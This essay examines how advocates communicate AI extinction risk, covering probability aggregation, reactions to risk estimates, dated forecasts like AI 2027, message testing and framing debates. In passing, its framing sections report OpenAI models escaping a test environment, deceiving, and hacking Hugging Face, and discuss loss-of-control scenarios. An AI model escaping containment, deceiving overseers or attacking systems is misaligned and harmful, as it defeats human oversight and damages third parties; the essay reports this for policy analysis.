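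Much of the disagreement was about the word "we", which Seth used to mean humanity and the employee used to mean MIRI. A speaker can truthfully say both that humanity does not know whether superintelligence would be safe and that MIRI is nearly sure it would not be. The employee did not object to citing experts with lower estimates of the risk and said that MIRI's drafts already did. Giving only the range of expert estimates would mislead listeners who assumed the speaker's own estimate was near the middle. Giving only MIRI's view is honest if the speaker clearly labels it as MIRI's, but a legislator may then learn about the disagreement from an opponent.

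Neither of them had evidence about how audiences react. Seth came to doubt part of his prediction because he thought some people would hear "50%" and say "roll the dice", but he still expected most to be appalled.

### Turning many estimates into one

Seth thought that "some say 99%, others 1%" would leave the public with a vague figure of about 50%. That figure is right only if the two camps are equally large. If a third of experts said 99% and two thirds said 1% (proportions invented to keep the sums simple), three common ways of combining their answers would give very different results.

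- The median, the answer of the expert in the middle, is 1%.
- The plain average is (1/3 × 99%) + (2/3 × 1%), or about 34%.
- The geometric mean of the odds is about 18%. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Raising each to the power of its camp's share and multiplying gives 99^(1/3) × (1/99)^(2/3) ≈ 0.216. Converting back to a probability gives 0.216/1.216, or about 18%.

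The plain average makes sense for someone who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which, and so might as well believe an expert picked at random. The geometric mean handles new evidence better. If a discovery leads every expert to double their odds, the combined odds double too. The plain average would rise only from 33.7% to 34.5%, whereas a person who doubled their own odds from 33.7% would be at about 50%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme answers. If the worried third said 99.9% instead of 99%, the plain average would stay at about 34%, but the geometric mean would rise to 32%. A single answer of exactly 0% would make it zero.

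Any single figure for "what experts think" depends on how their answers are combined. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a campaigner who quotes the mean is as accurate as an opponent who quotes the median. A communicator can avoid the problem by describing the spread of estimates, or at least by saying whether the figure is a mean or a median.

### How people heard "more than 10%"

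Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to MyJoyOnline, he also called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself.

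Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that people outside took it as a safety warning. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to fix it.

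The comparison with airline risk is only partly fair. Airline passengers understand risk as a rate, because there are records of how often aircraft crash. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, and another careful person could look at the same evidence and say 1% or 60%. Still, the public did not simply misunderstand him, because a sincere one in ten chance of everyone dying is a reason for caution whether it comes from crash statistics or from ignorance. Research can reduce that ignorance, so it might move his figure a long way in either direction.

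Other well-known estimates are hard to compare with Hubinger's, which had a ten-year limit and gave only a lower bound. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much besides extinction. Listing these estimates together makes them look like agreement, even though they don't all measure the same thing.

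People also disagreed about why Hubinger had said it. Many took it for a public relations gaffe. Others saw it as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Coxon's post supports a third explanation, that Hubinger was simply being candid. Coxon wrote that senior people tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. The remark could have been both candid and a gaffe, since people can embarrass their employer by saying what they sincerely believe. The marketing explanation fits the facts less well, because prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years and "we do not yet have a plan" is an odd thing to advertise to investors. Anthropic may still have gained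 from looking powerful.

The title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, treats a risk estimate as a threat. That reaction is understandable given who was speaking. An outside critic who says "more than 10%" is warning people about somebody else's project, but when a developer says it, listeners want to know why he is still building the thing. Wording the probability more carefully does not answer that question.

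Different wording might still have prevented some confusion. The remark about existing models was easy to leave out, and The Indian Express, for example, quoted the 10% without it.

### A book with a near-certain title

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state MIRI's near-certainty in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that everyone will die. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. The publisher's summary says it is "not too late to change course", and Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt.

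The title's claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so converting it to a p(doom) means multiplying by the chance that somebody does. A person who is 95% sure of the claim and thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will prevent superintelligence from being built would put the chance of extinction by this route at 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A reporter who described that person as 95% sure that humanity is doomed would be badly wrong.

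Commenters on Howe's post debated the same claim nine months before the book came out. The MIRI employee said the claim doesn't require alignment to be hard, only that companies, as things stand, would build superintelligence before solving alignment. The employee agreed that the claim fails if alignment happens by default. Seth replied that companies would do some alignment work, and would probably take the problem much more seriously once they had a capable system. Another commenter thought that even if a superintelligence with almost totally alien goals took over completely, "we all die" was only 25–50% likely to be a good description of what followed, because the AI might keep some people alive out of slight kindness or as part of a trade. Someone can therefore accept most of MIRI's argument and still reject the certainty in the book's title.

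The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A rank compares a book's sales with those of other books that week, so it doesn't show how many copies were sold. One commenter there wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a wiki article on the book, David Shariatmadari, the *Guardian*'s non-fiction books editor, called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future had a responsibility to read it. *The New Yorker* put it on its list of the year's best books. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room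 with annoying students on their first mushroom trip.

Some of the more useful criticism came from people who already took the danger seriously. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by a reader who had looked forward to the book because so many respected researchers had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The reviewer expected a detailed account of how modern AI works, why advanced versions could be dangerous and why current safety work will probably fail, but did not find one. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, which a commenter quoted under MIRI's fundraising appeal, called the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Such complaints are more damaging to a book that says everyone dies than to one that calls extinction a serious possibility, because near-certainty requires every step of the argument to hold.

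A stark title also makes readers wonder whether the authors are cranks. A commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said they check endorsements when unsure how seriously to take a book, and thought good endorsements were unusually helpful for a book with a title like this.

In his review of the book (*Book Review*, Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander observes that MIRI and the moderates both hold their positions honestly, and that each side also thinks its own message is the better publicity. That coincidence should make each side a little suspicious of its own reasoning.

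The launch showed that a near-certain message can reach the bestseller lists and get a respectful hearing in a major newspaper. Seth's fear of mockery also came true, in another major newspaper. The launch was not a controlled test, because there was no otherwise identical book with "may" in the title to compare it with. A survey at a Harvard event about the book offers some evidence about persuasion, which is harder to achieve than attention.

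### Forecasts with dates

A date makes a warning vivid, but it also lets people declare the warning false once the date passes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known example. This scenario follows a fictional company whose AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027, and it has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation.

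Eli Lifland and his co-authors chose concrete detail because they thought claims about the future were frustratingly vague. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving one such detail a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said that an AI's exact goal is very hard to predict, so any specific version will be unlikely. Readers often find a detailed story more believable because of the same details that make it less probable.

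The year in the title caused more trouble. It was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances for each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%, and there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

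AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the authors' median arrival dates for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

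Newspapers reported the change as a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The authors complained that several outlets had compared their old mode with a new median, and had attributed results based on Lifland's more cautious assumptions to Kokotajlo. They also admitted that they had not reported the old medians very prominently. Putting a year in the title had also made it likely that readers would remember only the year.

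Critics have accused forecasters who say AGI is near of crying wolf. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, warned that nobody might listen when real AGI arrived. *Consider chilling out in 2028* raises the possibility that one group of forecasters wanted a timeline short enough to frighten people rather than one they believed, and the concern that repeated alarms exhaust those who take them seriously. One of the forecasters replied that he had believed the timeline was that short. By then his median was the end of 2028, about a year later than before.

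Sincerity answers the accusation of manipulation, but it doesn't win back a listener who has stopped paying attention. A better defence is to publish revisions in both directions and grade one's own predictions, as the AI 2027 team has done. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The team also acknowledged being wrong about China, which had not yet merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and said their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. They graded themselves, but anyone can check the grades against the original scenario.

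The forecast dates have since moved back towards the year in the title. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought both AGI medians forward by about a year and a half. Then METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up had been below 4% even in their fastest model. All of them now think that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work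 will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors and could not firmly explain why their previous model had failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares their concern, puts the probability of the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

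As of early December 2026, events have neither confirmed nor refuted the scenario's central date. The people who wrote it off in January were too quick, and so is anyone who now calls it vindicated, since a forecast that moved by years in both directions within twenty months could easily move again. The forecast is also now conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If campaigners win a slowdown, the date will pass without incident and critics will call it another false alarm, so the forecast has to include that condition from the start.

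Vaguer forecasts would be safer for a speaker's reputation but harder to learn from. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated a chance of about 6% that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true. It still gave the company some credit for making predictions at all, but said it would be better if they were more precise and included earlier milestones that people could check.

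### Wordings that include the disagreement

In September Paul Christiano expressed two levels of confidence without using numbers. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "if that happens then most people could die". He was evidently surer of the loss of control than of the deaths, but "could" fits anything from 1% to 90%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested giving words such as "likely" a consistent meaning, as intelligence analysts do.

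Outcomes need to be described with the same care. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might "no longer be in control of our future" within 3–12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others use them to mean a gradual loss of influence.

An organisation that is nearly certain could say:

> We believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Most AI researchers are less worried than we are. In a 2023 survey, about half put the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or less. We think those estimates are far too low and would like to explain why.

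This keeps MIRI's view intact and tells the listener about the disagreement before an opponent can. The speaker should be ready to explain that the two estimates are not quite comparable, because the survey figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence.

A researcher in Hubinger's position could say:

> I think the risk from today's models is low, but there is more than a one in ten chance that their successors kill everyone within ten years, and I would not accept that risk. This estimate is my judgement, not a measurement, and other researchers' estimates range from almost no chance to near certainty.

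Here the remark about today's models is in the same sentence as the number, so a journalist who quotes the sentence has to quote both. In the last line, the writer accepts the public's reading of the figure instead of complaining about it.

For a forecast with a date, the condition and the chance of being wrong can go in together:

> If nobody slows AI development, we think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. There is a good chance it will take years longer, and some forecasters who share our concerns think it probably won't happen by then. We want governments to act now because we cannot rule out the early date.

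If human researchers are still in charge when 2028 arrives, the forecasters will have to admit that the outcome they considered less likely happened, but their reason for acting early does not depend on the date being right.

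## Choosing which danger to lead with

An organisation that fears human extinction from AI can open with job losses or with children who confide in chatbots, and raise extinction later or not at all. Choosing which aspect of an issue to put first, and in what words, is called framing. It affects how many people listen and which laws they demand.

People who favour opening with present harms usually argue that extinction lacks salience. Many Americans accept the danger when a pollster asks about it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults in mid-September, soon after Coxon's resignation, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of that and 26% a moderate one. But agreeing with a pollster doesn't show that someone considers the issue important. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January,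 AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It may well have climbed further since the summer.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The fullest case against leading with extinction is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They begin by arguing that when the public does not care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and that the technology lobby in Washington was strong. Advocates therefore need large numbers of people to demand action, and years of prominent warnings about extinction had not led them to do so.

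The paper's evidence includes a chart of Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped whenever the press reported that someone had died after confiding in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose along with the August 2025 jump. But people often search for topics they will never campaign about, and the paper acknowledges that search data are volatile.

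The main evidence is a message test, a survey that compares how people respond to different messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, they saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Their choices were meant as a guide to what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative.

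Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the pattern held across all groups is slightly too strong.

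The method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes people pick one winner and one loser among the messages in each question. On an ordinary rating scale, an agreeable respondent could give every message eight out of ten.

Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 sets of four messages, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. Suppose respondents picked one message as best 600 times, as worst 1,200 times, and as neither the remaining 1,740 times (these numbers are invented). Its simple score would be (600 − 1,200) / 3,540, or about −0.17.

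A message's score shows how it compared with the other 17, not whether it persuades people. Every question yields one best and one worst, so the 18 scores average roughly zero however good or bad the messages are. Some would score below zero even if all 18 would send people to their representative's office. The test also had no group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether any of the 18 changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go further than their method allows when they call existential risk messaging "ineffective". They have better support for saying that more Americans in October 2025 said jobs would move them than said extinction would, which is relevant to an organisation that has only one sentence and must choose between the two.

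Their other figures fit this narrower reading. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites polls in which about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. People seem about equally worried by each danger when asked about it separately, but they rank extinction lower when they have to choose.

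Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can also lower the theme's average. The mental health average rose to zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Somebody could probably write better extinction messages than the three tested, but they would have to be much better to score higher than the jobs theme.

Jobs may also be a weaker theme than their score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found something similar in a survey experiment that gave people forecasts of transformative AI arriving as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made respondents only slightly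 more worried and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Children may be the safer theme. Scores varied least among the three messages about them, so the exact wording mattered less, and people without children ranked the theme second.

The paper's authors have a stake in its conclusions. Seismic and Blue State specialise in reaching the public, and the paper recommends campaigns of the kind they run. They had also made their argument before the message test, which they present as validating it. On the other hand, they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not looking for a reason to dismiss extinction. Someone who doesn't run such campaigns should repeat the test, preferably with newer messages, since the original test predates the events of 2026.

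Seismic also looked for an audience that was both worried about AI and likely to take civic action. It sorted its five-country sample into 20 clusters based on answers to 15 questions, each of which paired two opposed statements. It recommends addressing two of these clusters. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly, protest more than average and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are more affluent and slightly older, vote and sign petitions, and worry less about themselves than about future generations. An extinction message might do better with World Guardians than with the general public, but the message test has no separate results for them.

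### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score, all inferred from research on other subjects. They say they have no direct evidence that these apply to AI.

The paper suggests that people avoid thoughts of their own death. Terror management theory holds that a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, often by dismissing whatever reminded them. The supporting studies come from fields such as cancer care and advertising, which are far from AI policy. The paper also raises a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved the public. It replies that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so they could imagine such a disaster happening to them. That explains why the film felt real, but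 not why a film about mass death failed to trigger the defences the theory predicts. If anything, a more vivid reminder should trigger them more strongly.

Poor intuition about exponential growth is better established. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people underestimate quantities that keep multiplying, and even educated people who know about the bias are prone to it. This could well make *AI 2027* seem far-fetched, because its story depends on AI speeding up the work of improving AI. But people who underestimate how fast AI is improving should also underestimate its effect on employment. So the bias may explain why AI seems less urgent than it should, but not why people worry more about losing jobs than about extinction.

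The remaining explanation is that nobody has personally experienced an AI takeover. The paper bases this on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This is also a stretch, because remembering a message is not the same as acting on it, but it fits the results best with one adjustment. The messages about children did well with people who have none, so their effect may depend on how easily someone can picture the harm, whether or not it is their own. This is related to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If difficulty picturing the harm is the main obstacle, warnings of loss of control should become more persuasive once there is a real example to point to.

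### From present harms to future ones

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The consultancy Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to a script, which showed researchers which passages they liked. The script that worked with all four groups presented the dangers in this order.

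1. Present harms: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face break-in and the model's deception.
3. Future catastrophe: people using AI to cause mass harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Remedies: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

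In the first round, participants supported the remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The case for worrying about catastrophe was less successful. It relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The case that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable.

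This is what we would expect if a lack of examples had weakened the extinction message, but other things also changed between the rounds. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, after which participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek* unprompted. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores. Its work is best used as a source of promising scripts to test on larger samples.

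The evidence for presenting the dangers in this order is weaker than the evidence for the incident. Engagious assumed from the start that it had to establish credibility by discussing present harms before raising catastrophe, and it describes no group that heard the dangers in another order. A script that opened with the break-in might have worked as well or better.

It is also unclear who paid for the research. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm as a message refinement consultancy that works for clients, but its findings on AI name no sponsor. The client probably favoured regulation, since the findings refer to a "pro-safety script" and an "opposition script". Participants found the opposition script's claims about health, food and the economy hard to believe, but opponents of regulation probably didn't write that script, and their own arguments might be more convincing.

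The last step, remedies, may matter as much as the first. Kendall-Taylor (2026) warns in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that talk of apocalypse and inevitability draws attention away from solutions. Engagious found that details helped here as well. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular measures. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that government could enforce them. A speaker should therefore be ready to say who would check compliance.

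A short statement in this order might run:

> Many parents worry about what chatbots say to their children, and many people worry about their jobs. A different kind of problem arose this summer, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked another company. That incident did not threaten humanity. But companies are building much more capable systems, and we fear that people could lose control of one for good, and that everyone could die. This sounds like science fiction, and many experts think it unlikely. We think it is likely enough that the law should require independent tests, prompt reports of incidents like this one and a reliable way to shut these systems down.

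The speaker mentions extinction within a minute, so nobody has to discover it later on the organisation's website. The weak point is the step from the break-in to everyone dying. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport looks at the same incident and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The incident shows that a model can get out of a test and attack a company without instructions to do so, but not that a future model could defeat every attempt to stop it. A speaker who implies that it shows both is making too weak an argument for the conclusion.

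### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Many critics object to any mention of extinction, wherever it comes in a speech. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that AI already enables discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, spreads hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and helps employers underpay workers. They consider these harms the real threat and human extinction an imaginary one. They also think policy should rest on sound research, and that too much of what the industry publishes about its own systems is hype that outsiders cannot reproduce.

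A *Nature* editorial that year similarly urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. It added that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that treating extinction as the most important risk leads wealthy countries to invest in preventing future suffering while ignoring people in the global South whom AI is already harming.

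Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised the objection again in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about their own systems. She told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*) that existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. She thinks the companies are more comfortable discussing extinction than surveillance, war or the environmental impact of data centres. Even Kokotajlo, who fears extinction, told the same reporter that all the talk was dissipating political will instead of turning it into action.

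These critics make at least two claims, one of which is that extinction is too speculative to deserve attention. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers this claim with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Researchers' estimates for AI are far higher. His rule does not determine which estimates to trust, but it means that someone who wants to drop the subject has to be very sure it is safe to do so.

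The other claim is that attention is limited, so talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Price asks why people should not care about both, though he accepts that time and money are finite. Experiments could test whether people can care about both.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms.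 In later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale (significant) |
| 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact −0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline); likelihood +0.36 (not significant) |
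| 3 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 on a 5-point scale, impact +0.11 and likelihood +0.07 on 10-point scales (none significant) |

The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or stayed the same, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is the drop in perceived impact in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the studies and corrected for the number of tests, since with so many, some will look significant by luck. After the correction, the probability of seeing such a drop by chance was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. Contrast might also explain it, since biased hiring may look smaller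 to someone who has just read about human extinction, even if they care about biased hiring as much as before.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is hard to explain if they were picturing everyone dead, and it fits the suspicion that many people do not take in what "extinction" means when they read it in a survey.

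The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. Hoes was careful to say, in a University of Zurich press release, that one discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of the other. Some safety advocates have been less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study and says the distraction claim is simply not true.

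The survey did not test Shoker's complaint. A survey respondent can raise every rating at once, but a legislative committee with one hearing slot, an editor with one front page or a foundation with one grant has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study such choices, and five headlines could not show the effects of years of coverage. To test the critics' claim where it is strongest, someone would have to track hearings, bills, news coverage and research money over time, and see whether work on discrimination or surveillance shrinks when extinction is in the news.

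The British House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. This shows that some lawmakers worry about distraction, but not that anything has distracted them. Advocates who want to answer critics can do more than cite a study. For example, they can ask for incident reports that cover discrimination and fraud as well as escapes by AI systems, which would give people who work on present harms something they can use.

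### Honesty, and laws for the wrong danger

An advocate who fears extinction can talk about jobs without misleading anyone, since many people sincerely worry about both. But an organisation may be misleading its listeners if it talks about jobs only to reach an audience. They will assume that it campaigns because of jobs, and will judge its proposals accordingly. Soares made the same complaint about advocates who bring up bioweapons because they are easier to discuss than superintelligence.

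Engagious' order largely avoids this, because the same audience hears about present harms and extinction in one sitting. Trippenbach and colleagues' plan spreads the sequence over years. Campaigners would first mobilise people around everyday harms, then present each harm as evidence that AI needs governing as a whole, hoping that the resulting laws would also reduce catastrophic risk. The plan is public, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read it.

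Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from a partisan newsletter, accuses one group of posing as a movement of everyday people while serving the agenda of donors who fear AI doom. The charge may or may not be fair, but it is easy to make against any organisation whose advertisements and funders emphasise different dangers. If a campaign said on its own page that it also works to prevent extinction, critics would have much less to expose.

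Laws are a harder problem. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over teenage suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against more dangerous systems. But they concede that it could equally lead to age limits, parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public and leave the rest of the industry alone. They compare the outcome they hope for with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be treated as one issue, "the environment", but they offer the comparison as a way of thinking about the problem, not a prediction.

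Leading with a present danger such as child safety can produce disappointing legislation. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a child-safety bill in the US Congress that would exempt chatbot developers from liability if they had only contextual clues that a user was too young. Bereaved parents thought the bill catered to big technology companies, and sceptics suspected that such bills let politicians look busy while holding off stronger rules. Even a strict child-safety bill would have done nothing about a model that escapes from a test.

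Job loss fits the plan even less well than harm to children. If people are angry about unemployment, the natural remedies are retraining, better benefits or a tax on automation, and none of those makes an AI system easier to control. A perfectly obedient system might put more people out of work than an unreliable one. Jobs won the paper's message test, but its example of a narrow harm leading to broad safety law is about suicide. If advocates join a wider campaign against AI, other people may also write the demands. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, and notes that one of the coalition's bills for an American moratorium did not discuss how to reach an international treaty.

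One way round this is to choose the remedy first and then the danger that best explains why it is needed. Someone who wants compulsory testing and incident reports can lead with the Hugging Face break-in, because those measures would help against both the next break-in and something much worse. Engagious' participants supported such measures without believing in catastrophe, so the advocate may not need extinction to win the argument and can mention it to be candid. Anyone who wants to halt the most advanced AI worldwide for decades, as MIRI does, has to persuade people that extinction is a real danger, because neither lost jobs nor a hacked company would justify a halt.

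## Finding out whether minds have changed

An organisation that wants to persuade people that extinction is a real danger needs to know whether it has succeeded. Applause and friendly emails are weak evidence because they come mostly from people who already agreed. A survey can provide better evidence, but it has to show that people's beliefs changed, that the message caused the change, and that the change lasts long enough to affect what they do. Most studies of messages about AI risk test only some of these.

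### A talk at Harvard

Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, anonymously polled the audience before and after an event there on 11 March 2026, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and the AI safety community. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The main poll question, on the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, but Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

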